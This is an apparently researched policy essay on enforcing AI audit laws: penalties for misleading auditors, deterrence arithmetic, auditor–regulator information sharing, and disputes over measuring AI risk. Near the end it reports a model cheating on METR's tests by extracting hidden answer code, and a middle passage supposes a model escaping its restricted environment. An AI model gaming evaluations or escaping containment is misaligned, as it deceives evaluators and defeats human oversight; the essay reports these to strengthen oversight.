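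This list includes lying to the auditor, because the ban on misleading statements covers private statements as well as public ones. It also covers half-truths. The act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect a company whose engineers honestly believed that a fault had spoiled the second set-up, but they would have to explain why they hadn't told the auditor that.

Refusing access is not on the list. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without access does not meet the act's requirements, since the subsection requiring the audit also entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary materials. That argument would be strong if the auditor refused to sign a report, but if the auditor signed one anyway, the developer could respond that the audit was completed. A case based on delay would be weaker still, because the act sets no deadline for answering the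 auditor.

New York has the same maximum fines as Illinois, and California's maximum is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither New York nor California requires an audit, so neither penalizes obstructing one.

### The lie that the federal bill leaves out

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would fine a developer up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a new violation. These fines would apply to the duty to give access in both the yearly compliance audit and assessments by an independent verification organization (IVO). Access must be "timely", so a long delay would also be a violation, although a court would have to decide when the violation began. The U.S. Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive developers' reports. In June, the sponsors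 had already proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

The bill has no rule against a developer knowingly misrepresenting material facts to an IVO, though it prohibits false statements elsewhere. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in a model report. It may not misrepresent or omit material facts in the report it sends to the Under Secretary of Commerce after an IVO's assessment. False information in its registration carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent material facts in its own reports.

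The duty to give access closes part of this gap. A developer that falsely says it tried only one set-up has also withheld the records of the other, and could face the daily fine until it hands them over. But a developer can also lie without withholding records. Suppose it gives the auditor every document, including all 400 transcripts, but falsely claims that an engineer found a fault in the second set-up before release. The bill has no clear penalty for that claim.

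General federal law probably covers some of these lies. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies about a material fact in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The liar does not have to speak to an official. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a defence contractor's employee gave his employer false answers on a security form, and the employer passed them to the government. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew a federal agency was involved.

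An IVO would send its assessment straight to the Under Secretary, so a developer's lie repeated in that assessment would resemble the one in *Yermian*. A lie to a compliance auditor would be harder to prosecute, because the auditor reports to the developer, which then sends the government a redacted copy. Section 1001 also covers concealment, but courts generally require proof of a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact. An IVO gets access "upon request", so the developer could argue that it had no duty to disclose a test the IVO hadn't asked about.

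Under section 1519, it is also a federal crime to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The section might apply to an employee who deleted the 28 successful transcripts because an IVO was coming, but not to one who followed a routine deletion schedule.

This is all untested because the bill is not law. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence about statements to auditors and IVOs. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly has suitable wording. Under that bill, it is a violation to make a materially false or misleading statement, "or to omit a material fact", in a certification that a developer files with the Attorney General.

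### Fines as a share of turnover

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover is above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. The provider is liable if it intentionally or negligently ignores a formal request for information, refuses access to the model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Because it explicitly covers incomplete information, Article 101 addresses misleading omissions more clearly than the other AI laws.

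Article 101 covers the Commission's own inquiries, including those by experts it appoints. A developer would not be liable under it merely for misleading a private evaluator it had hired. Under the Digital Services Act, however, the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its turnover for breaching the act, including the duty to cooperate with the private auditor who carries out its yearly audit.

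| Law or bill | No answer | Late answer | False answer | True answer that misleads | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Companies Act, s. 501 | Up to £1,000 | Up to £1,000 | Up to 2 years' prison | Up to 2 years' prison | Usually the person asked |
| Irish Companies Act | Up to 5 years' prison | The same, after two days | Up to 5 years' prison | Uncertain | The officer or employee |
| SEC Rule 13b2-2 | Not covered | Not covered | Civil penalties; prison if wilful | Civil penalties; prison if wilful | Directors and officers |
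| Illinois SB 315 | Not listed | Not listed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | No express rule; the same fine if it withholds records | No express rule; the same fine if it withholds records | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Art. 101 (answers to the Commission) | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same, after the deadline | The same | The same | The model's provider |

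### The record of enforcement

Successful cases under these sections are effectively unknown in Britain, according to a 2021 opinion article published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The article gives its author's view, not the institute's, and contains no count of prosecutions. It attributes the lack of successful cases to the low penalties. Misleading an auditor carries at most two years in prison, compared with seven for shoplifting goods worth more than £200, so prosecutors dealing with a major accounting scandal may see little point in bringing the charge.

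Prosecutors may also be able to bring a more serious charge, fraud by false representation, which carries up to ten years in prison in England. A manager who deceives an auditor has often deceived investors too. A lack of cases under section 501 therefore does not prove that everyone who lies to an auditor goes unpunished.

The article also criticises the rule that stops prosecutors from using people's answers to an auditor as evidence against them. It calls the rule a "get out of jail free card", which is an exaggeration because the rule has an exception for prosecutions under section 501. But the rule does make fraud harder to prove. If a manager lies when an auditor demands an answer, the prosecutor cannot use that lie to prove fraud, and has to find other evidence or charge only the lesser offence.

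Directors give auditors a standard letter confirming facts about the accounts, and the article also complains that the letter's wording is often too general to support a prosecution. This problem is easier to fix, because an AI auditor could ask for written answers to narrow questions. An answer such as "we tried one set-up" is much easier to disprove than "we have provided all relevant information".

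The British government promised a draft audit reform bill in July 2024, but Parliament has not passed one. Section 501 still carries the penalties that the article called inadequate.

The author contrasts Britain with the United States, where the SEC actively and successfully pursues managers who mislead auditors. Some managers have gone to prison. In 2010 a jury convicted the former chief executive of Brocade, a network equipment maker, of offences that included lying to the company's accountants about backdated share options, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months. The same year, in *United States v. Goyal*, an appeals court overturned the conviction of a software company's former finance chief because the evidence did not show that he had knowingly misled the auditors.

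Courts in financial cases can start from detailed accounting standards, but a court in a case about AI tests would first have to decide whether a 14% success rate in an unofficial set-up was a material fact.

### What silence is worth

Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have treated the decision to break a rule as a sum. In this version, a company answers its auditor truthfully if

*p* × *F* > *V*

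where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the concealment, *F* is the penalty, and *V* is what the concealment is worth to the company.

Suppose the developer in the example has a turnover of $10 billion, and that admitting the 14% result would force it to withdraw the model for a month to add safeguards, at a cost of $50 million. The table shows how likely punishment must be for honesty to be cheaper.

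| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of turnover | Equivalent turnover | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.03% | 2.6 hours | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, 90 days | $90 million | 0.9% | 3.3 days | 56% |
| EU AI Act, 3% | $300 million | 3% | 11 days | 17% |

The Illinois fine would not deter this company even if the company were certain to pay it. The Attorney General could get a larger sum by treating each false statement as a separate violation. Ten false statements could then bring fines of up to $28 million, which is still less than the company would save. The act does not specify how to count violations, and the court must consider their severity.

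Other members of Congress have proposed higher daily fines. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to slow or shut down, includes penalties of up to $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At that rate, 90 days would cost this developer 1.8% of its turnover. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for defying its own emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act's only prison sentence, of up to ten years, is for wilfully defying those orders.

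The table shows the laws at their strongest because it uses their maximum penalties. It also treats the chance of punishment as fixed, when the developer controls much of it. A lie about the second set-up can be punished only if somebody learns that the set-up existed, which the lie conceals, and an attorney general then sues and wins. If the chance of discovery is 20%, and the chances of a lawsuit and of a win are each 50%, the overall chance is only 5%. The expected EU fine then drops from $300 million to $15 million, and a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the $50 million saving.

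Daily fines have an advantage here because they grow while the lie remains hidden. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would reach $1 billion after 1,000 days. But this would help only if the lie broke the duty to give access and the court imposed close to the maximum for the whole period.

### Refusals are easier to catch than lies

An auditor knows when a developer refuses to answer, but may never notice a lie. If both carry the same fine, a company with something to hide has a financial incentive to lie. Suppose a refusal always leads to a $90 million fine, and a lie has a 5% chance of leading to the same fine. The expected fine is then $90 million for refusing and $4.5 million for lying. To make the two equal, the fine for lying would have to be 20 times as high as the fine for refusing.

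British law is at least right to punish lying to an auditor more severely than failing to answer, with prison for the first and a small fine for the second. The FRONTIER Act gets this backwards. It sets a clear daily fine for refusing an auditor, which is easy to see, but leaves misleading one, which is hidden, to a disputed reading of the access clause or to general criminal law.

A fine for the original statement can also make concealment more attractive. If the model report was misleading, a developer that gives the auditor the 14% result is providing evidence of its own violation, and it may avoid a fine by withholding the result. A legislature could reduce this problem by lowering the fine for developers that correct a statement before the auditor finds the error. If the reduction is too generous, however, developers might publish the flattering figure first and correct it only when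 an audit approaches.

Higher fines are not enough on their own, so it makes sense to look for evidence that the developer cannot hide by giving a misleading answer. The 200 runs in the second set-up used computing time, which should appear in the company's internal usage records. Employees and contractors remember running tests. The auditor could compare a random month of computing records with the list of tests it received. If checks like these raised the overall chance of punishment from 5% to 20%, a 3% fine would outweigh the $50 million.

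### Who inside the company pays

The deterrence calculation assumes that a company acts as a single decision-maker in its own interest, but a research manager may leave out a result to meet a launch date. If the company later pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost. The manager may by then have collected a bonus and left, and the Illinois act has no penalty for him.

Personal liability gives individuals a reason to cooperate with auditors, but it can also punish the wrong person. The British and Irish duties to answer auditors cover junior employees, who may not know which results the company's leaders chose to publish. An engineer who fears prison may refuse to speak without a lawyer and then say as little as possible. A fairer rule would fine the company for refusing access and punish individuals only for knowingly or recklessly making false statements.

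Another way is to make a senior person sign a certificate. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed that AI executives certify their companies' safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a legislative framework that she has not introduced as a bill. The same idea could work for audits if the certificate were narrow enough. For example, an executive could certify that the auditor has a complete list of cyber tests on the released model, and that she has asked the heads of the relevant teams to confirm it. She would then have a personal reason to find out about the second set-up.

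### Court orders, published gaps and unsigned reports

An injunction orders the developer to hand over the records, which a fine may not achieve. British law preserves the auditor's own right to apply for an injunction, so the auditor does not have to wait for a prosecutor. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the attorneys general could apply. The Illinois act does not provide for injunctions, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place. An Illinois auditor could write a right of access into its contract and sue if the developer broke it.

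In the example, a court could order the developer to produce the records of every cyber test in every set-up. If the developer disobeyed, the judge could impose further fines for contempt or jail a responsible officer. But an injunction is useful mainly against an open refusal, because an auditor who believed the lie about a single set-up would see no reason to go to court. Even after a refusal, a contested case could take weeks, while the model stayed on sale.

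An auditor can usually publicise a refusal sooner by describing it in the audit report, as an IVO would have to. An Illinois auditor must describe the information it reviewed, and could add, "The developer did not give us records of cyber tests outside its safety framework." This sentence would not help a competitor or a hacker, so the developer would struggle to justify redacting it. If a developer redacted too much of an IVO's report, an attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. Neither the federal compliance audit nor the Illinois audit has such a review.

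The harm to a developer from an unfavorable audit report would depend on who reads it. Business customers, insurers and investors might ask what the developer was hiding. Stock exchanges require listed companies to file audited accounts, but neither American text requires a clean audit report before a developer can sell its model. A developer with loyal customers might accept a month of bad press rather than stop sales for that long.

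In Illinois, the auditor's strongest response to a refusal may be to withhold its signature. The developer would then have failed to obtain the required audit and would have no compliant report to publish, both of which are punishable breaches. If the Attorney General treated these as two violations, the maximum penalty would be $4 million. That is trivial for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, but a lawsuit would let the state demand the test records and question employees under oath. An engineer who then denied that the second set-up existed would risk prosecution for perjury.

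## Information passing between auditors and regulators

If an auditor finds the 14% result in the constructed example, it knows something that the regulator doesn't. The regulator may in turn hold a confidential incident report that would have shown the auditor where to look. The auditor has usually promised the developer secrecy, and officials who reveal a company's secrets may be committing a crime, so neither can freely tell the other what it knows. Legislatures can solve this with an information gateway, a legal provision that lets people pass on information they would otherwise have to keep confidential. British financial regulation has gateways in both directions.

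### The British auditor's duty to report

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, did much of its business from London and hid huge losses with false accounts. Two firms shared its audit until 1987, so neither saw the whole group. Price Waterhouse then took over the whole audit and passed some concerns to the Bank of England in 1990. The Bank of England formally commissioned a report from the firm in March 1991 and received its full account of the fraud only in June. The Bank of England and other supervisors shut BCCI on July 5.

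In 1992, British law allowed a bank's auditor to speak to the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality, but did not require it. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry into the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), recommended that year that this right become a duty. The government made the change in 1994, and a European directive followed in 1995. Bingham also found that the Bank of England had not pursued the truth about BCCI rigorously enough, a failing that a reporting duty could not have corrected.

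The current version is in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under section 342, the auditor of a regulated financial firm breaches no duty to its client by giving the regulator information or an opinion, whether or not the regulator asked for it, as long as the auditor acts in good faith and reasonably believes it is relevant to the regulator's work. Section 343 gives the same protection to auditors of companies closely linked to the firm, such as its parent.

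Regulations made in 2001 set out when the auditor must report to the regulator, and none of the grounds requires proof. The main one is a reasonable belief that the firm may have broken a relevant requirement and that the breach may be of material significance to the regulator. The auditor must also report if the firm may be unable to stay in business, if it may no longer meet the conditions of its authorisation, or if the auditor cannot give the firm's accounts a clean report.

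An auditor who resigns or is removed by the firm must also tell the regulator without delay whether the circumstances include anything the regulator ought to know. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act has such a rule, so a developer could drop an auditor who kept asking about other test set-ups without anyone having to tell the government why.

In August 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined PwC £15 million, the first time it had fined an audit firm for breaking the reporting duty. In 2016, PwC had audited London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to the public. The company gave PwC inaccurate and misleading information, and a senior person there behaved aggressively towards the auditors. PwC came to suspect fraud. It later satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate and signed them, but it never told the FCA about its suspicion. The company collapsed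 in January 2019, owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors.

So the duty arises when the auditor has the suspicion, and a later clean opinion does not cancel it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, an auditor who suspected that staff had hidden the 14% result would have to report that suspicion promptly, even if it later accepted that a fault had spoiled the second set-up.

The case is weaker evidence that reports prevent harm. Dame Elizabeth Gloster's 2020 inquiry found that the FCA had failed to supervise the company effectively despite warnings from other people, so the FCA might also have mishandled one from PwC. The fine also came eight years after the audit.

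### Section 10A and the American preference for the board

If the auditor of a listed company learns of a possible illegal act, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires the auditor to go to the company first. The auditor must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. It must report its conclusions to the full board only if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not taken proper remedial action, and the auditor expects to have to resign or depart from its standard report as a result.

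The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and show the auditor that it has done so. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day, even if the auditor resigns.

The SEC received only 29 such reports between January 1996 and mid-May 2003, according to the Government Accountability Office. That is about four a year, with thousands of listed companies and in a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The low count would be a sign of success if the threat of a report persuaded many other companies to correct their accounts. But auditors can also avoid the duty by deciding that management's response was good enough, and it is impossible to tell from the count how much each explanation contributed.

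This design suits problems that a company can fix privately before anyone is harmed, but it suits AI less well because a developer may already have released the model. If the developer in the example responded to its auditor by promising better tests next time, an auditor under section 10A might well accept that as remedial action. The regulator would not be told, and customers would keep using a model that may exceed the company's own danger threshold.

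### What an IVO would tell the government

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is closer to the British approach, but only for the largest developers. An IVO would send its assessment report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore could not see the finished report first and negotiate its wording, although the IVO could still show it a draft. The lead assessor would have to certify that the report omits no material information.

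Between these reports, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding of acceptable risk was no longer valid, that its recommended corrections were no longer adequate, or that the developer had given the Under Secretary inaccurate or misleading information after an assessment. Suppose the IVO approved the developer's safeguards in January, discovered the second set-up in early March, and decided on March 10 that its approval was no longer valid. Its supplemental report would be due by March 17. If it sent the report that day, the developer would have until March 24 to describe its planned corrections, and the IVO would then have up to seven days to give an opinion on them. The Under Secretary would have both by April 7.

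The 72-hour referral to the Secretary of Commerce applies only when the IVO determines that a catastrophic risk is imminent, which the bill defines as present or impending. The Secretary could then suspend the model. A 14% success rate on a cyber test probably would not qualify by itself, because it does not show that the model could cause catastrophic harm. Transcripts showing that the model could take down a hospital network might qualify.

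All these deadlines start when the IVO "determines" something. A British auditor has to report what may be true, whereas an IVO in PwC's position could keep investigating for months before any deadline began. It could choose to report sooner, because the bill lets an IVO refer any violation of its section to the U.S. Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in, but Bingham thought a right of this kind was insufficient.

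Section 5(n) lets the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General see the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials on request. The supporting materials matter more, since the Under Secretary should already have the report. Government experts could use the transcripts of all 400 runs to check the IVO's reasoning.

It is less clear what officials could do next. If a risk was serious but not imminent, the Under Secretary could order another assessment. But the bill's list of fines does not cover a developer that files a correction plan and then ignores the IVO's advice. Commerce might be able to address this by regulation. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, wants Congress to give the government more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

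Officials get the report of the bill's yearly compliance audit from the developer, not directly from the auditor. Even if the Under Secretary asks for the report, the developer need only provide a redacted copy. But section 4(f)(2)(C) requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Since the developer must publish the audit report, this seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full text. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and Congress should clarify which one applies.

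### The redacted report in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General the right to see the audit report on request, but only "with redactions". The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

The Attorney General therefore has to decide whether to sue a developer after reading a report that the developer has redacted. An official who doubts the developer's justification for a redaction has no quick way to check it. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether a redaction in an IVO's report was too broad, and could read the unredacted report in private to do so.

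The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain the full report sometimes. The act exempts from the state's freedom of information law any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General, along with any of the auditor's working papers they receive. A developer might hand these over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit.

An Illinois auditor who volunteered information to the state would be taking a risk. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements, and the act has no equivalent of section 342 to override them. A court might refuse to enforce a contract that hid a serious danger from the state, but few auditors would want to bear the expense of testing this. An auditor's employee could try to claim the act's whistleblower protection, but the Illinois General Assembly clearly wrote it with the developer's own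 staff in mind.

The legislature could fix this with two sentences. One would give the agency and the Attorney General access to the unredacted report, which the act's existing exemption would keep from the public. The other would protect an auditor who contacts either of them in good faith.

### Can the regulator tell the auditor where to look?

Information passing from the regulator to the auditor could matter more in the example, because an auditor who does not know that the second set-up exists has nothing to report. Suppose that the model, while in use inside the company, escapes from its restricted computer environment with software tools that it had in the second set-up but not the first. Nobody is hurt, but the developer reports a loss of control to the Commerce Department, as the FRONTIER Act would require. An official who reads that report could tell the auditor to ask for every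 test in which the model had those tools, which would lead the auditor to the 14% result.

In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act bars the FCA from disclosing confidential information about a firm's business without the consent of both the firm and whoever supplied the information. An official who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to two years. Section 349 allows the Treasury to create exceptions, called gateways. One of these lets the FCA disclose information to anyone if this helps the FCA do its own job. A supervisor who suspects that a firm has misstated its assets can therefore tell the firm's auditor, who must then keep the information secret too.

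Permission to share information achieves little if auditors and regulators do not use it. In 2011 a House of Lords committee found that bank auditors and regulators had held few meetings in the run-up to the financial crisis, and called this a "dereliction of duty" by both. Parliament now requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, to maintain arrangements for sharing information and opinions with their auditors. The PRA's code of practice provides for regular meetings, with the most frequent contact for firms whose failure would do the most damage. Meetings let supervisors raise worries that are too vague to justify a formal letter.

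If either British regulator has a specific concern, it can order a review by a "skilled person" under section 166 without waiting for the next audit. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the reviewer or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays. Anyone who provides the firm with relevant services, including its auditor, must give the reviewer reasonable assistance. Under the FCA's rules, the firm's contract with the reviewer must let the reviewer talk to the FCA directly.

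Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could at any time require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or an IVO to prepare one, including after a critical safety incident. But can the Under Secretary give the IVO the incident report that prompted the order?

 

The bill contains no clause that clearly allows this. It requires the Under Secretary to limit incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", a phrase that more naturally describes government staff than a private assessor's. Under a separate federal law, the Trade Secrets Act, officials who disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority face dismissal and up to a year in prison, so a cautious official would probably not share it. Writing the permission into the bill would be safer than having Commerce try to create it by regulation, because the Supreme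 Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a regulation provides that authority only if it rests on a power that Congress granted.

In Illinois, the agency and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list auditors as recipients. Officials might not know who a developer's auditor is, because the developer's registration does not have to name one. The escape in the example would probably not count as an incident in Illinois, since it injured nobody. It might appear in one of the developer's regular summaries of internal-use risks, but only officials with a specific need to know may read those.

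Auditors can partly get around the missing gateway by routinely asking every developer for copies of everything it has filed with any regulator. An IVO should get them, because incidents clearly bear on whether the safeguards work. An Illinois auditor has a slightly harder argument, because its audit covers the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor can hardly check that without seeing any incident reports.

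This workaround fails if the developer never filed the report, or if the regulator's information came from someone else, such as a whistleblower, a rival company or an intelligence agency. Classified information is also hard to share with auditors. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have introduced a bill under which the National Security Agency would examine powerful models before release. If the agency knew that foreign hackers were using tools like those in the second set-up, it could not tell an auditor who lacked a clearance. Congress could require each IVO to employ a few people with clearances.

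### From one regulator to another

BCCI also exploited the gaps between supervisors, since no single country's authority was clearly responsible for the whole group. The European directive of 1995 then widened the range of bodies with which supervisors could share confidential information. The legal provisions that permit such sharing in Britain, known as gateways, now list the authorities that may receive the information and the purposes for which they may use it. Two authorities acted against PwC after the collapse of London Capital & Finance. The FCA penalised it for failing to report its suspicions, and the Financial Reporting Council, which disciplines auditors, fined it about £4.9 million for failings in the audit.

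American AI regulators would have fewer channels for sharing information. Illinois may send incident reports to the federal government, but its list of recipients does not mention California or New York. This may not matter much for incidents, because a large developer will usually have to report them directly to each state. However, only Illinois requires an audit, and officials elsewhere will see only the published version.

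The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, IVO reports and referrals. One clause requires the developer to send them a redacted copy of each IVO report, but another entitles them to the IVO's reports and doesn't mention redactions. Only the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General have an express right to the full version. Rep. Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting, according to the Politico account that Lau and colleagues cite, so these rules on access will matter more if it passes.

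The July text has no provision for sharing reports with foreign regulators. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with it. Such an agreement would be useful for the United States because the same models are sold there and in the EU.

### The case against sharing

Developers' most serious objection is that their staff will become guarded. An engineer who would tell an auditor frankly about a botched test may say much less if the auditor could repeat it to the government the next day. This is a real drawback, and a rule that made auditors report everything would probably put an end to frank conversation. The British rule limits the problem by requiring reports only on matters that may be of material significance to the regulator. A duty to report is also easier on the auditor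 than a right to report, because the auditor can tell an angry client that it had no choice. Auditors who depend on candour alone are already vulnerable. London Capital & Finance misled PwC even though no report to the FCA had damaged their relationship.

Another worry is that secrets will leak, since every extra copy of a file is another target for thieves. Copies held by the government are not especially safe. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would receive the IVO reports. But regulators rarely need the most valuable secrets. They can learn that a model succeeded in 28 of 200 runs without holding its weights, and they can read the transcripts of successful attacks at the developer's offices. The federal bill also requires Commerce to set up a secure method for submitting reports.

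Most American appeals courts that have considered the question have held that a company which shows privileged documents to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else, including people who are suing it. Congress lets banks give privileged material to their federal supervisors without waiving the privilege towards others, and it could do the same for AI developers. Until then, an auditor can send the regulator the test results and leave out the legal advice about them.

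Public-records requests are the easiest of these problems to solve, but the federal bill solves this one only in part. It exempts IVO reports and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The exemption does not mention copies held by the U.S. Attorney General, or the incident reports and compliance audits under another section of the bill. A general exemption for confidential commercial information would probably protect most of these, but only after a dispute about each request. Each state's records law would govern copies sent to its attorney general. Illinois has more thorough exemptions, which cover incident reports, internal-use summaries, full audit reports and working papers.

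### Who would learn of the second result

Suppose the auditor has found the 14% result and thinks the model report was misleading. The table shows where that information would go. The British and section 10A rows are based on the assumption that a legislature had applied those rules to AI audits.

| Rule | Who tells the government | What officials receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Redacted audit report | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
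| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Redacted report; probably a full copy for the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The IVO | Full report; supporting materials on request | In the next six-monthly report, or within 7 days of determining that an earlier finding no longer holds |
| British auditor's duty | The auditor | Information and the auditor's opinion | Promptly, once it reasonably believes there may be a significant breach |
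| Section 10A | The board, or the auditor if the board fails to | Notice from the board, or the auditor's report | Within one or two business days of the report to the board, if management has not fixed the problem |
| EU AI Act, Art. 92 | An expert appointed by the Commission | The expert's findings | When the Commission has ordered an evaluation |

In Illinois, what the Attorney General can learn depends heavily on what the developer redacts. The developer could reasonably redact the instructions and tools in the second set-up, because they might help a hacker. It would find it much harder to justify redacting the 14% figure, which is of no use to a hacker. But if it redacted the whole paragraph and gave "cybersecurity" as the reason, the Attorney General would have to sue to see the text.

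The public would see the same redacted report as Illinois officials. Under the federal bill, the developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the IVO's six-monthly report within 30 days, but this rule does not apply to supplemental reports. If the IVO found the second set-up in March, Commerce could know about it months before the model's users did.

Incident-reporting rules would not cover the result, because a success on a test is not an incident. Without the auditor, the regulator would learn of the second set-up only if an employee reported it or if the model later did something similar outside the test.

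## Why there is no agreed measure of AI safety

If the auditor in the constructed example finds the 14% result and the regulator learns of it, they could still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. They could disagree about what to measure, because a cyber test doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, or about how to measure it, since one set-up gave 3% and the other 14%. Even if they both accept 14%, they may disagree about how much risk is too much, because the developer chose the 10% limit itself.

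Better tests could settle whether the figure is 3% or 14%, but not whether 10% is the right limit, because that depends on how much people gain from the model and who would be harmed if it went wrong.

### What to measure

OpenAI most closely tracks three kinds of capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It adds a capability to this list only if it can measure that capability. This rule makes sense for a list of things to test, but it can exclude a danger just because nobody has found a good test for it. OpenAI puts a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, for example, on a separate list for further research.

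OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, a decision that Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice, does cover harmful manipulation. An auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its framework therefore needs to know which of the two is meant.

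Companies and legislatures also disagree on how large a harm must be to count as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, while the threshold in the Illinois act is 50 casualties or $1 billion. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could be a catastrophe under the Illinois act without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

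### Validity and reliability

A test is valid if it tracks the danger it is meant to track, and reliable if repeating it gives roughly the same result. A model might score 95% every time on a quiz about hacking terms, but that would be little evidence of whether it can break into a network. A realistic simulated attack would be a more valid test, but with only ten runs each time, the model could easily score 10% one day and 30% the next.

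In June 2026 METR (2026) had trouble with both when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to find the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR does this by giving a model software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half.

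GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
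| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect *h*.

Choosing between these rows is a question of validity. A model that steals the answer demonstrates a skill that should worry anyone concerned about hacking, without demonstrating that it can do the task. Reliability is also poor, because even under METR's usual rule the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

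The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can change the model's score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first harness let the model keep only the notes it chose to carry forward. The second also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the model's reasoning turned off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%.

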